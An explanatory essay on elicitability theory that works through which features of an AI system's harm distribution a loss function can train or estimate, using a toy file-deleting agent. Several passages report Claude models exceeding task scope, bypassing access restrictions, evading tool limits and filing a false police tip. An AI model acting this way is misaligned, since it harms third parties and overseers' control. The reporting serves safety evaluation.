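# Which Features of an AI's Behavior a Loss Function Can Train

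## Behavior distributions, losses and three ways to train

Elicitability theory is the study of which features of a probability distribution a forecaster can and cannot find by minimizing an average penalty. This branch of statistics has spread to economics, finance and machine learning. It bears on artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems in a similar way. They choose a loss function, a formula that assigns a number to each result, and adjust the system until the average of that number is low. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, treat the study of elicitable features as the study of which statistics a program can compute by minimizing an average loss over data.

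One developer may care about the average quality of a system's answers, another about how often the answers do harm, and a third about the worst thing the system could ever do. A loss function that serves one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.

All of these aims concern probabilities, because a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and most AI agents) does not have one fixed answer to a prompt. It produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a random draw picks one. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, write the probability of a whole output as the product of these steps. For an output $o$ with tokens $o_1, \dots, o_T$ and a prompt $x$,

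$$p(o \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(o_t \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}).$$

The *behavior distribution* is the full set of these probabilities, one for each possible output, for a single prompt or over a stated mix of prompts. It can include very different behaviors even on a single task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

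### A toy system with four outputs

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up space on a server, and the agent can produce only one of four outputs. Each output has a *cost*, a number that is higher the worse the output is.

| Output | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A: deletes temporary files | 0 | 0.9 |
| B: gives up and deletes nothing | 1 | 0.09 |
| C: deletes an employee's work | 10 | 0.009999 |
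| D: deletes the customer database and its backups | 10,000 | 0.000001 |

The costs are arbitrary, and a real developer would struggle to defend any particular set. But they show how much our judgment of this agent depends on which *feature* of the distribution we compute. A feature is any quantity that depends on the distribution as a whole. Statisticians call it a "functional" or "property".

The mean cost is $0.09 \times 1 + 0.009999 \times 10 + 0.000001 \times 10{,}000 = 0.19999$. The harm rate is the probability that the cost exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 5, outputs C and D count as harmful, so the harm rate is 0.01. The tail average is the mean cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outputs. For $\alpha = 1\%$, the worst outputs are again C and D, and their mean cost is $(0.09999 + 0.01)/0.01 = 10.999$. The upper endpoint, the highest cost the agent produces with nonzero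 probability, is 10,000. The mode, the most probable output, is A.

These features change very differently when the probability of D, the catastrophe in the last row, changes. The next table shows their values if D becomes ten times as likely and if it never happens. In both cases, only C's probability changes to compensate.

| Feature | Original | D ten times as likely | D removed |
|---|---|---|---|
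| Mean cost | 0.19999 | 0.2899 | 0.19 |
| Harm rate (cost above 5) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Tail average (worst 1%) | 10.999 | 19.99 | 10 |
| Upper endpoint | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Mode | A | A | A |

The harm rate does not change, since a deleted database and a deleted folder each count as one harmful output. A threshold of 100 would fix that but would no longer count C. The upper endpoint falls sharply when D disappears, but it is the same whether D happens once in a million runs or once in a hundred thousand. The mean includes D, but the loss of the whole database accounts for only 5% of it.

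### Why rare outputs matter

An output with probability $p$ turns up about $np$ times in $n$ queries. At a billion queries, then, a one-in-a-million failure happens about a thousand times. In a test of a thousand queries the chance of seeing it even once is about 0.1%. These are realistic sizes. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They call the chance that a given query produces a given behavior its "elicitation probability", a use of the word that has nothing to do with elicitability. If the $n$ queries have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one failure is

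$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

For the toy agent this comes to 63% after a million queries and is practically 100% after ten million.

Safety training tends to produce distributions of this shape. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that undesirable outputs are often frequent in freshly trained models, and later training and guardrails push them into the tails of the distribution. They become improbable, which is a gain, but a test that finds none of them does not show that they are gone. Better sampling helps somewhat. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws outputs from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them to match the original. It can estimate harm probabilities of around one in ten thousand from 500 samples, where plain sampling would find no harmful output about 95% of the time.

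Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unwanted actions of this sort by its Claude models. The models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits on a tool. In one case, on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and it filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

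The rate of such actions is harder to state because it depends on the mix of prompts. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four more serious incidents, comprising seven runs, in which Claude models had broken into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity, so the rate was about one run in 69 million. The transcripts came from several models and many kinds of tasks, and all seven runs took place in tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet, so this figure is not a harm rate for any one system. In a simulated replication of such a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time.

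One in 69 million and 80% are both accurate, but readers learn little from either figure unless the developer also reports the mix of prompts behind it. The mix can also change after release. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that users who attack a model with adversarial prompts can make failures far more common than they were in training.

### How a score recovers a feature

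Suppose now that an analyst wants to know the mean cost of the toy agent, cannot see the table, and can only watch the agent run. The analyst reports a number $r$, the agent then produces an output with cost $y$, and a formula $S(r, y)$ turns the two into a penalty. This penalty is the *score*, and lower is better. A single score depends on luck. The quantity of interest is the *expected score*, the average over the behavior distribution:

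$$\mathbb{E}[S(r, Y)] = \sum_{o} p(o)\, S(r, c(o)),$$

where $c(o)$ is the cost of output $o$ and $Y$ is the cost of a randomly drawn output.

Take squared error, $S(r, y) = (r - y)^2$, and write $m$ for the mean of $Y$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(r - Y)^2] = (r - m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The variance does not depend on the report, and the other term is zero when $r = m$ and positive everywhere else. The expected score therefore has exactly one minimum, at the mean, for every distribution with a finite variance. An analyst who knows nothing about the agent and adjusts $r$ until the expected squared error stops falling ends up at 0.19999, and this is what it means for a loss to recover a feature.

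A different score recovers a different feature from the same agent. Under absolute error, $S(r, y) = |r - y|$, the best report is the median, which is 0 for the toy agent because $y = 0$ for 90% of its outputs. The expected absolute error is about 0.20 at $r = 0$ and about 0.36 at $r = 0.2$, which is close to the true mean. Neither the median nor the mean is wrong. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, makes the general point that once the score is fixed, the optimal forecast is whatever minimizes the expected score. Choosing a score therefore also chooses a feature, even if unintentionally.

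A feature is *elicitable* if some score recovers it in this way. In Frongillo and Kash's definition, a score elicits a feature if, for every distribution in a stated class, the feature's value is the unique report that minimizes the expected score. The requirement that this hold for every distribution matters most, because a score that gave the right answer for the toy agent and the wrong one for its neighbor would be useless to an analyst who does not yet know which agent they are studying.

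Elicitability is also a claim about expected scores, which in practice means scores on unlimited data. If the analyst watches only a thousand runs, D almost certainly does not occur, and the best report on those runs will be near 0.19, the mean for an agent that never deletes databases. Squared error still recovers the sample mean, but the sample does not include D, the output the analyst had most reason to worry about.

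### Prediction, imitation and policy optimization

People use "training" to refer to at least three different minimization problems. The problems look similar when written out, so it is easy to apply a conclusion about one to another without noticing.

In *prediction*, the agent stays as it is and somebody estimates a feature of it. The analyst above was solving a prediction problem:

$$\min_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p}\,[S(r, c(o))].$$

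The minimization is over the report $r$, with the behavior distribution $p$ held fixed. When there are many prompts, the report becomes a function of the prompt, usually a second neural network. Fitting this function with squared error is ordinary regression, and it recovers the mean cost for each prompt. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) draws the same connection between regression and other scores, including those used in quantile regression.

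In *imitation*, the report is an entire distribution $q$ over outputs, and the score compares it with outputs drawn from the data:

$$\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p}\,[S(q, o)].$$

Developers solve a problem of this form when they train a language model on text. The usual score is $-\log q(o)$, which is small when the model gave high probability to the text that came next. Its expectation is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. The theory of prediction also covers imitation, which *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) treats as the case in which the feature is the distribution itself. The score doesn't depend on how harmful an outcome is. A model that imitated the toy agent perfectly would delete the database once in a million runs, because the agent does.

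*Policy optimization* changes the behavior. A *policy* is the trained system seen as a distribution over outputs that training can alter. Write it $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the system's adjustable parameters. The problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p_\theta}\,[c(o)].$$

This is the core of reinforcement learning as developers apply it to language models. Zhao and colleagues state it as maximizing the average reward, which is the same as minimizing the average cost when cost is defined as the negative of reward. The expectation is now taken over a distribution that depends on the parameters $\theta$, so each adjustment changes the distribution from which the next outputs come. There is no longer a report to compare with anything.

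The three problems give different results for the toy agent. Prediction with squared error yields the agent's mean cost, 0.19999, and leaves its behavior unchanged. Imitation produces a second agent that behaves like the first. Policy optimization, if nothing restrains it and it runs to its minimum, produces an agent that always chooses A, which lowers the mean cost from 0.19999 to 0.

Elicitability theorems concern prediction and imitation. They state conditions that a feature must meet to be elicitable, the best known being that the distributions sharing a given value of the feature form a convex set. The theorems take the distribution $p$ as given, so even a theorem that holds for every $p$ does not determine which $p$ a training run will arrive at.

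So a negative theorem does not by itself show that training cannot control a feature. When policy optimization drives the toy agent to output only A, the upper endpoint falls from 10,000 to 0 without anyone having to estimate it. A positive theorem does not guarantee success either. The mean is elicitable, but a training run has to work from samples, and Zhao and colleagues observe that the standard algorithms directly lower the probability of a bad output only if that output comes up during training. In 100,000 draws from the original toy agent, the chance that D comes up at least once is a little under 10%.

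The theorems still apply where a policy-optimization run contains a prediction problem. Several common algorithms train a critic, a second network that estimates the average reward the policy can expect, and use its estimates to decide which outputs to make more likely. At any one moment the critic is making estimates about a fixed policy, so elicitability theory can identify which features of the policy's costs a critic could learn. A developer who wanted the policy to lower some other feature, such as the tail average, could try to train a critic for that feature, and would then need to know whether any score recovers it. Showing that better estimates of the feature lead to a policy with a lower value of it also requires an argument about the policy's updates.

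## The conditions a feature must meet to be elicitable

For most features, two short mathematical tests determine whether any score can recover the feature. Both tests use the fact that an expected score is an average over outputs. If a company sends 30% of its requests to one agent and 70% to another, a report's expected score for the combined system is 30% of its expected score for the first agent plus 70% of its expected score for the second. An elicitable feature must be compatible with this averaging, and several features that developers care about are not.

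### Strict consistency and the class of distributions

Write $\mathcal{F}$ for a class of possible distributions of the cost $Y$, and $T(F)$ for the value of a feature $T$ at a distribution $F$ in that class. A score $S$ is *consistent* for $T$ on $\mathcal{F}$ if no report ever beats the true value, that is, if

$$\mathbb{E}_F[S(T(F), Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_F[S(r, Y)]$$

for every report $r$ and every $F$ in $\mathcal{F}$. The score is *strictly consistent* if the two sides are equal only when $r = T(F)$. By the earlier definition, the feature is elicitable on $\mathcal{F}$ exactly when it has a strictly consistent score. Without the word "strictly" the definition would be empty. As Brehmer (2017) notes in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, a score that gives every report the same penalty is consistent for any feature at all.

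Changing the class of distributions can change whether a feature is elicitable. Squared error has a finite expectation only if $Y$ has a finite variance, so it cannot elicit the mean of costs with heavier tails. But in the expansion $(r-y)^2 = r^2 - 2ry + y^2$, the last term does not depend on the report $r$. Dropping it leaves the score $r^2 - 2ry$, which ranks reports the same way and needs only a finite mean. Brehmer uses a more general version of this score to show that the mean is elicitable on the larger class.

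Shrinking the class makes elicitation easier, since the inequality then has to hold for fewer distributions. If the class contains only one known distribution, every feature is elicitable by a score that penalizes distance from the known answer, but the elicited answer provides no new information. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) covers a less trivial case, quantiles whose level varies with the cost. These features are elicitable on a restricted class, but for some choices of the varying level no score elicits them on the class of all distributions. Statisticians therefore call a feature "not elicitable" when it is not elicitable on any class they would consider reasonably rich, a standard that Brehmer admits is subjective.

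For AI systems the class should be rich. An analyst who studies an unfamiliar agent can rule out very little in advance. The class should also contain mixtures, because real systems are full of them. If two agents have the cost distributions $F_0$ and $F_1$, and a router sends a share $\lambda$ of requests to the agent with distribution $F_1$, the combined system has the distribution

$$F_\lambda = (1-\lambda)F_0 + \lambda F_1.$$

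A change in the mix of prompts has the same form. A class is *convex* if it contains every such mixture of its members.

### Convex level sets

The *level set* of a value is the set of all distributions at which the feature takes that value. Kent Osband showed in his 1985 doctoral thesis that an elicitable feature must have convex level sets, meaning that if two distributions share a value of the feature, every mixture of them in the class must have that value too.

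The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that $S$ is strictly consistent for $T$ and that $T(F_0) = T(F_1) = t$. Then for any other report $r$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{F_\lambda}[S(r,Y)] &= (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{F_0}[S(r,Y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{F_1}[S(r,Y)] \\
&> (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{F_0}[S(t,Y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{F_1}[S(t,Y)] = \mathbb{E}_{F_\lambda}[S(t,Y)].
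\end{aligned}$$

The inequality holds because $t$ has a better expected score than $r$ for both agents. So $t$ is the unique best report for the mixture, and strict consistency implies $T(F_\lambda) = t$. Navas (2026), in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*, points out that the argument requires only that the expected score be linear in the distribution. It assumes nothing about how the score depends on the report, so it also applies to more elaborate loss functions.

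The variance, a natural measure of how erratic an agent is, fails the test. An agent whose cost is always 0 has variance 0, and so does an agent whose cost is always 1. A system that chooses between them by a fair coin flip has variance $1/4$. Any score for the variance would have to rate the report 0 above the report $1/4$ for each of the two agents. The expected score for the coin flip is the average of the expected scores for the two agents, so 0 would also rate above $1/4$ there, even though $1/4$ is correct.

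Brehmer works out the general case. If $F_0$ and $F_1$ have means $m_0$ and $m_1$ and variances $v_0$ and $v_1$, the variance of the mixture is

$$(1-\lambda)v_0 + \lambda v_1 + \lambda(1-\lambda)(m_0 - m_1)^2.$$

A mixture of two distributions with equal variances and different means therefore always has a larger variance than either one. The last term is zero when the means are equal, so the problem does not arise for distributions with mean 0 and finite variance. For these distributions, the variance is the mean of $Y^2$, and the score $r^2 - 2ry^2$ elicits it. This is of little use for costs, because an analyst who does not know the variance of an agent's costs will rarely know their mean.

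Skewness and kurtosis fail in the same way, as Frongillo and Kash (2012) recall in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*. The tail average does too. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists the mean, quantiles, ratios of expectations, and expectiles among the elicitable features. Expectiles generalize the mean roughly as quantiles generalize the median.

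The variance can still be calculated directly from a thousand costs from one agent on one prompt. But no score can train a neural network to predict the variance if the network sees a single output for each prompt and reports only the variance. Elicitability also matters to people who train a predictor in some other way but then tune or test it by its average loss, as Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*.

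According to *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025), the variance becomes elicitable if the score may depend on two independent observations instead of one. The variance is the expected value of half the squared difference between two independent draws, $(y-y')^2/2$, so squared error against that quantity elicits the variance, at least for bounded costs. Osband's argument no longer applies because a pair of outputs from a mixture can include one output from each agent. In the coin-flip example, half of all pairs differ and each of those contributes $1/2$, so the average is $1/4$, the correct variance. A developer who can run an agent twice on the same prompt can use such a score, but logs of a deployed system often contain only one output for each prompt.

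### When convex level sets are enough

Steinwart and colleagues proved that Osband's necessary condition is also sufficient for features that are single real numbers and meet some regularity conditions. Their result concerns the class of all distributions with a bounded density relative to a fixed finite measure. If the cost can take only finitely many values, as it does for the toy agent from the previous section, this class includes every distribution. The feature must be continuous, meaning that a small total change in the probabilities changes its value only slightly. It must also be "strictly locally non-constant", meaning that from any distribution whose value is not at either end of the feature's range, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can raise the value, and another can lower it.

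Under these conditions a feature is elicitable if and only if its level sets are convex. The theorem also guarantees a score with a stronger property, *order sensitivity*. If two reports lie on the same side of the true value, the one farther away has the higher expected score. This is useful because no training run reaches the exact minimum. With a merely consistent score, a report that scores close to the minimum could still be far from the true value, and a report could score worse as it moves toward the true value.

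The mean of a bounded cost meets all of the conditions. The upper endpoint does not, because it is discontinuous. An arbitrarily small probability of deleting the database raises it from 10 to 10,000. The mode of a continuous quantity also has convex level sets without being elicitable on rich classes, so features like these need a different test.

### Features that jump along a mixture

In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) give a condition that rules out elicitability. Suppose a feature has different values $x_0$ and $x_1$ for two distributions $F_0$ and $F_1$, and its value for every mixture of them is either $x_0$ or $x_1$. Then the feature is not elicitable on any class that contains the two distributions and all their mixtures.

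To prove this, suppose that a strictly consistent score $S$ exists, and compare the two reports by the difference in their expected scores,

$$D(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{F_\lambda}[S(x_0,Y) - S(x_1,Y)] = (1-\lambda)D(0) + \lambda D(1).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the report $x_0$ is correct, so $D(0)$ is negative. At $\lambda = 1$ the report $x_1$ is correct, so $D(1)$ is positive. Since the graph of $D$ is a straight line, it crosses zero at some $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, and at that mixture the two reports have the same expected score. But one of them is the true value there, and strict consistency requires the true value to score strictly better than every other report, so no such score exists.

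The elicitable features avoid this problem by taking intermediate values. When two agents have mean costs of 0 and 1, the mean of their mixture moves continuously from 0 to 1 as the mixing weight changes, and at the weight where the reports 0 and 1 are equally good, some report in between is better than both. The upper endpoint has no intermediate values, because a mixture of two agents always has the higher of their two endpoints.

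Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2019) observe in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* that a discontinuous feature may still be elicitable, but its strictly consistent score can't be continuous. They also stress the assumption that expected scores are finite. The subtraction in the proof is undefined if both terms are infinite, and some features that fail the test become elicitable if infinite penalties are allowed.

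### The verdict "safe" or "unsafe"

Brehmer and Strokorb derive a corollary that is directly relevant to AI evaluations. On a convex class, a feature that takes only finitely many values is not elicitable unless it is constant. For a feature with two values, this follows immediately from the theorem, because every mixture must have one of those values. For a feature with more values, suppose it is elicitable, and consider the mixtures of two distributions on which it differs. Its level sets are convex, so each value occupies a single interval of $\lambda$. There are finitely many of these intervals, so at least two are adjacent. Take one mixture from each of two adjacent intervals. Between these mixtures, the feature takes only their two values, which contradicts the theorem.

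Suppose a company calls an agent "unsafe" if its harm rate is above 1% and "safe" otherwise. An evaluator reports a verdict and receives a score (lower is better) that depends on the verdict and on whether the agent's output was harmful. For a harm rate $p$, the difference between the expected scores of "unsafe" and "safe" is a straight line in $p$. Strict consistency requires this line to be positive at $p = 1\%$, where "safe" is the correct verdict, and negative at every $p$ above 1%. No straight line can do both, because a line that is positive at 1% is still positive at harm rates slightly above 1%. The toy agent's harm rate is exactly 1%, the point where every score fails.

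The failure looks less serious once we see how little it takes to repair it. Consider these penalties:

| Verdict | Harmful output | Harmless output |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 1 |

The expected penalty is $99p$ for "safe" and $1-p$ for "unsafe". The score therefore favors "safe" below a harm rate of 1% and "unsafe" above it, as the company wants. The company also wants a particular verdict at exactly 1%, but both verdicts have an expected penalty of 0.99 there, so the score favors neither.

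Statisticians deal with this by letting a feature have several correct values at once. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) defines $T(F)$ as a set of correct reports, and a score as strictly consistent if every report in the set attains the lowest expected score and no report outside it does. If both verdicts count as correct at exactly 1%, the table above is a strictly consistent score. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) treats such ties as necessary in any theory of multiple-choice features, since even the most probable outcome is ambiguous when all outcomes are equally likely.

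A tie-breaking rule would bring the problem back. Brehmer and Gneiting note that a score cannot make forecasters follow a rule for choosing among correct reports, because all correct reports have the same expected score. Frongillo and Kash prove more generally that if one report is the only correct one all the way up to a boundary, it must still be correct on the boundary. Their example is rounding a mean cost down. An agent whose mean cost is just under 2 gets the report 1, so 1 would also have to be correct when the mean cost is exactly 2, but rounding down gives 2.

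Adding a third verdict, "borderline", for agents at exactly 1% does not help either, because the corollary also excludes a single-valued feature with three possible values. Fissler and colleagues show that this conflict is general. Apart from degenerate cases, a feature can have a score that elicits one correct value or a score that elicits the whole set of correct values, but not both.

Allowing ties does not make every multiple-choice feature elicitable. Each answer's expected score is linear in the distribution, so the distributions for which an answer is best form a region with flat boundaries. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) illustrates this with a forecast of sun, rain or snow. The possible forecasts form a triangle with one corner for each certain outcome, and the question "which is most likely?" divides the triangle into three cells, each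 containing the points closest to one corner. In general, a multiple-choice feature with ties is elicitable exactly when its cells form a *power diagram*, a partition of this kind in which each cell may have a weight that enlarges or shrinks it. Frongillo and Kash credit the result to Nicolas Lambert and Yoav Shoham.

A plausible safety rule violates this condition. Suppose an agent counts as unsafe if it deletes an employee's work in more than 1% of runs or deletes the customer database in more than one run in a million. Then an agent that deletes employees' work in 1.5% of runs but never the database is unsafe, and so is one that deletes the database in 1.5 runs per million but never employees' work. A system that picks one of these two agents at random for each run, with equal probability, has rates of 0.75% and 0.75 per million, so it counts as safe. The unsafe agents therefore do not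 form a convex set, and no score elicits this verdict, even with ties. This is a more serious obstacle for a developer than the tie at exactly 1%, because it affects a whole range of agents and not just those on a boundary. The developer can avoid it by asking for two separate verdicts and scoring each with its own penalties.

Reporting the underlying rates is simpler still. The harm rate is the mean of a variable that equals 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, so squared error elicits it at any value, including 1%. With the reported rates, the company can apply any threshold, or combine two rates by any rule, without a new score. The penalties in the table have the 1% threshold built in. They also produce the same verdict for an agent with a harm rate of 0.99% and one with a harm rate of 0.0001%, though most customers would want to know about that difference.

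### Identification functions and gradients

Training a neural network usually means following gradients, and elicitability has a counterpart in those terms. An *identification function* for a feature is a function $V(r,y)$ whose expectation is zero exactly when the report is correct:

$$\mathbb{E}_F[V(r,Y)] = 0 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad r = T(F).$$

A feature that has such a function is *identifiable*. For the mean, $V(r,y) = r - y$ works. This is half the derivative of squared error with respect to the report, so each observed output pushes the report up or down, and at the true mean the pushes cancel on average. For the toy agent at $r = 0.19999$, output A occurs in 90% of runs and, averaged over all runs, pushes the report down by about 0.180. The other outputs push it up by about 0.072 for B, 0.098 for C and 0.010 for D, for a total of 0.180. D occurs in only one run in a million,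 but its push in that run is about 50,000 times as large as a single push from A.

The expectation of $V$ is linear in the distribution, just as an expected score is. If this expectation is zero at the same report for two agents, it is zero at that report for every mixture of them. Identifiable features therefore have convex level sets too, so the variance is not identifiable.

Different scores for the same feature have closely related gradients. Under suitable regularity conditions, a result known as Osband's principle states that every strictly consistent score satisfies

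$$\nabla_r\, \mathbb{E}_F[S(r,Y)] = h(r)\,\mathbb{E}_F[V(r,Y)],$$

where the factor $h(r)$ depends only on the report (the sign depends on the convention for $V$). A developer who replaces squared error with another score for the mean changes how strongly the pushes count at each report, but not where they cancel.

Steinwart and colleagues prove their sufficiency theorem by reversing this argument. If a continuous feature has convex level sets, the distributions for which its value is below $t$ form a convex set, as do those for which it is above $t$. A flat boundary separates the two sets, and the function describing that boundary serves as $V(t,\cdot)$. Integrating $V$ over the report gives a score. The proof shows that a suitable $V$ exists without constructing it, but for familiar features such as quantiles one can find it by hand.

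For reports that consist of several numbers, the last step can fail. A system of equations is the gradient of some score only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric, and there may be no factor $h(r)$ that makes it symmetric. Fissler and colleagues give the example of an interval that starts at the mean and extends just far enough to contain a stated share of outcomes. Such intervals are identifiable, but under mild conditions they have no twice continuously differentiable score. In a more extreme case, Navas finds that some ways of averaging lists of three or more probabilities have an identification function but no strictly consistent loss among those smooth enough for Osband's principle to apply. An analyst can still estimate such an average without a loss, by solving $\sum_k V(r, y_k) = 0$ on the data.

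## Average harm, harm rates and quantiles

Average harm, the harm rate and quantiles are all elicitable, but they can still be misleading about how safe a system is. A harm rate or a quantile can make an agent that occasionally destroys a database look safer than one that often makes small mistakes, and the average depends on the harm value the developer assigns to each outcome.

### Expected cost and harm rates

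Squared error is one of many scores that elicit the mean. Take any strictly convex function $\phi$, meaning one whose graph curves upward everywhere, and define

$$S(r,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(r) - \phi'(r)(y-r).$$

This is the height at $y$ of the graph above its tangent at $r$. Statisticians call it a Bregman score, and $\phi(y) = y^2$ turns it into squared error. Ziegel (2025), in *Point predictions and elicitability*, gives a short proof that it works. If $m$ is the mean of $Y$, then

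$$\mathbb{E}[S(r,Y)] - \mathbb{E}[S(m,Y)] = \phi(m) - \phi(r) - \phi'(r)(m-r),$$

which is positive unless $r = m$, because a strictly convex graph lies above its tangents. Under some smoothness assumptions no other scores are consistent for the mean, a result that Gneiting credits to Leonard Savage. The expectation of any function of the outcome is elicitable in the same way, as *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* notes, so the developer can assign costs to outputs however they like.

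Squared error also elicits a harm rate $p$, which is the mean of a variable that can only be 0 or 1. Statisticians call squared error on such outcomes the Brier score. The usual alternative is log loss, which is $-\log r$ after a harmful output and $-\log(1-r)$ after a harmless one. Its expectation has the derivative

$$\frac{d}{dr}\big[-p\log r - (1-p)\log(1-r)\big] = \frac{r-p}{r(1-r)},$$

which is zero only at $r = p$. This is as true for a harm rate of one in a billion as for one of 30%, although a rare harm takes far more samples to estimate.

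The two scores do differ in how they rank wrong reports. Suppose the true harm rate is one in a million, one monitor reports zero, and another reports three in a million. The monitor that reports zero gets the better Brier score on average, since its error is half as large. But it gets the worse log loss on average, because a report of zero incurs an infinite penalty as soon as a harmful output occurs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* points out that such disagreements about imperfect forecasts persist even with infinite data.

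The Brier score and log loss also rank models differently in practice. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models, which classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Llama-Guard 4 12B has a better average Brier score than ShieldGemma 27B (0.127 against 0.166) but a much worse log loss (1.69 against 0.51), a pattern that a few very confident mistakes would produce. For rare harms, log loss seems the better choice if the developer can accept its sensitivity to single examples.

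A score that belongs to a different feature can reorder imperfect monitors and even rank one of them above a monitor that is exactly right. Absolute error gave a report of 0 a better score than the toy agent's true mean, so an evaluator who ranks monitors by it may reward the one that never predicts harm. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who always predicted 0.05 had a mean absolute error of 0.96, while one who knew the true mean for each day had 0.97.

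### Quantiles and expectiles

The $\tau$-quantile is the cost that a share $\tau$ of outputs does not exceed. Its standard score is the *pinball loss*,

$$S_\tau(r,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-r) & \text{if } y > r,\\ (1-\tau)(r-y) & \text{if } y \le r. \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, a report that is too low costs 19 times as much per unit of error as one that is too high. To see where the expected loss is smallest, suppose that the costs have a density $f$, and write $F(r)$ for the probability that the cost is at most $r$. Then

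$$\mathbb{E}[S_\tau(r,Y)] = \tau\int_r^\infty (y-r)f(y)\,dy + (1-\tau)\int_{-\infty}^r (r-y)f(y)\,dy,$$

and differentiating with respect to $r$ gives

$$-\tau\,(1-F(r)) + (1-\tau)F(r) = F(r) - \tau.$$

As the report $r$ increases, the expected loss falls while less than a share $\tau$ of outputs lies below $r$ and rises once more than that share does. The loss is therefore lowest where $F(r) = \tau$.

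The toy agent has only four possible costs, so its expected loss is piecewise linear, but its slope between neighboring costs is still $F(r) - \tau$. For $\tau = 0.95$, the slope is $0.90 - 0.95 = -0.05$ between costs 0 and 1, and $0.99 - 0.95 = 0.04$ between 1 and 10. The expected loss is about 0.19 at a report of 0, 0.14 at 1 and 0.18 at 2, so the 0.95-quantile is 1. For $\tau = 0.99$, the slope between 1 and 10 is zero, so every report in that range is equally good. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) counts all of these values as quantiles, which is the set-valued treatment of ties from the previous section.

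The slope depends on how many outputs lie below the report, not on how far away the others are. If deleting the database had a cost of 10 billion instead of 10,000, the 0.95-quantile would still be 1. This is a defect for catastrophes, but it also means that a quantile requires only a ranking of outputs. A developer who can order outputs from best to worst, but cannot defend the numbers 10 and 10,000, can still identify the output at the 95% level. The mean cost also does not have to be finite. Ziegel shows that applying a bounded increasing function to the costs inside the pinball loss gives a score that works for any distribution with a unique quantile.

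The $\tau$-expectile is the report that minimizes squared error when outcomes above the report have weight $\tau$ and outcomes below it have weight $1-\tau$. The expectile at $\tau = 1/2$ is therefore the mean. Unlike a quantile, it depends on how large the costs are. If the database cost 1 million instead of 10,000, the toy agent's 0.95-expectile would rise from 1.85 to 19.2.

### Two agents with the same mean cost

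A clumsy agent deletes an employee's work in 10% of its runs, causing 10 units of harm each time. A dangerous agent deletes the customer database in one run in 10,000, causing 10,000 units of harm. Their other runs cause no harm.

| Feature | Clumsy agent | Dangerous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1 | 1 |
| Harm rate (cost above 5) | 10% | 0.01% |
| Harm rate (cost above 100) | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.95-quantile | 10 | 0 |
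| 0.95-expectile | 6.8 | 19.0 |

The agents have the same mean harm. Their harm rates with a threshold of 5 differ, but by this measure the dangerous agent is a thousand times safer. The 0.95-quantile makes that agent look perfect. A quantile at a level above 0.9999 would include the harm to the database, but at any level below 1, a sufficiently rare catastrophe leaves the quantile unchanged.

If the database were a thousand times as valuable, the dangerous agent's mean cost and expectile would rise about a thousandfold, while its harm rates and 0.95-quantile would stay the same. The expectile gives the ranking most people would want here, but it is hard to explain to anyone who has to set a limit on it. The tail average, covered in the next section, also responds to severity and is easier to interpret.

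Reporting harm rates at several thresholds is a simpler fix. The rates at 5 and 100 together show that one agent does frequent minor damage and the other does rare major damage, and a predictor can learn both rates with ordinary log loss. The rates still put no upper limit on the damage, since an output that does damage of 101 counts the same as one that does damage of 10 billion.

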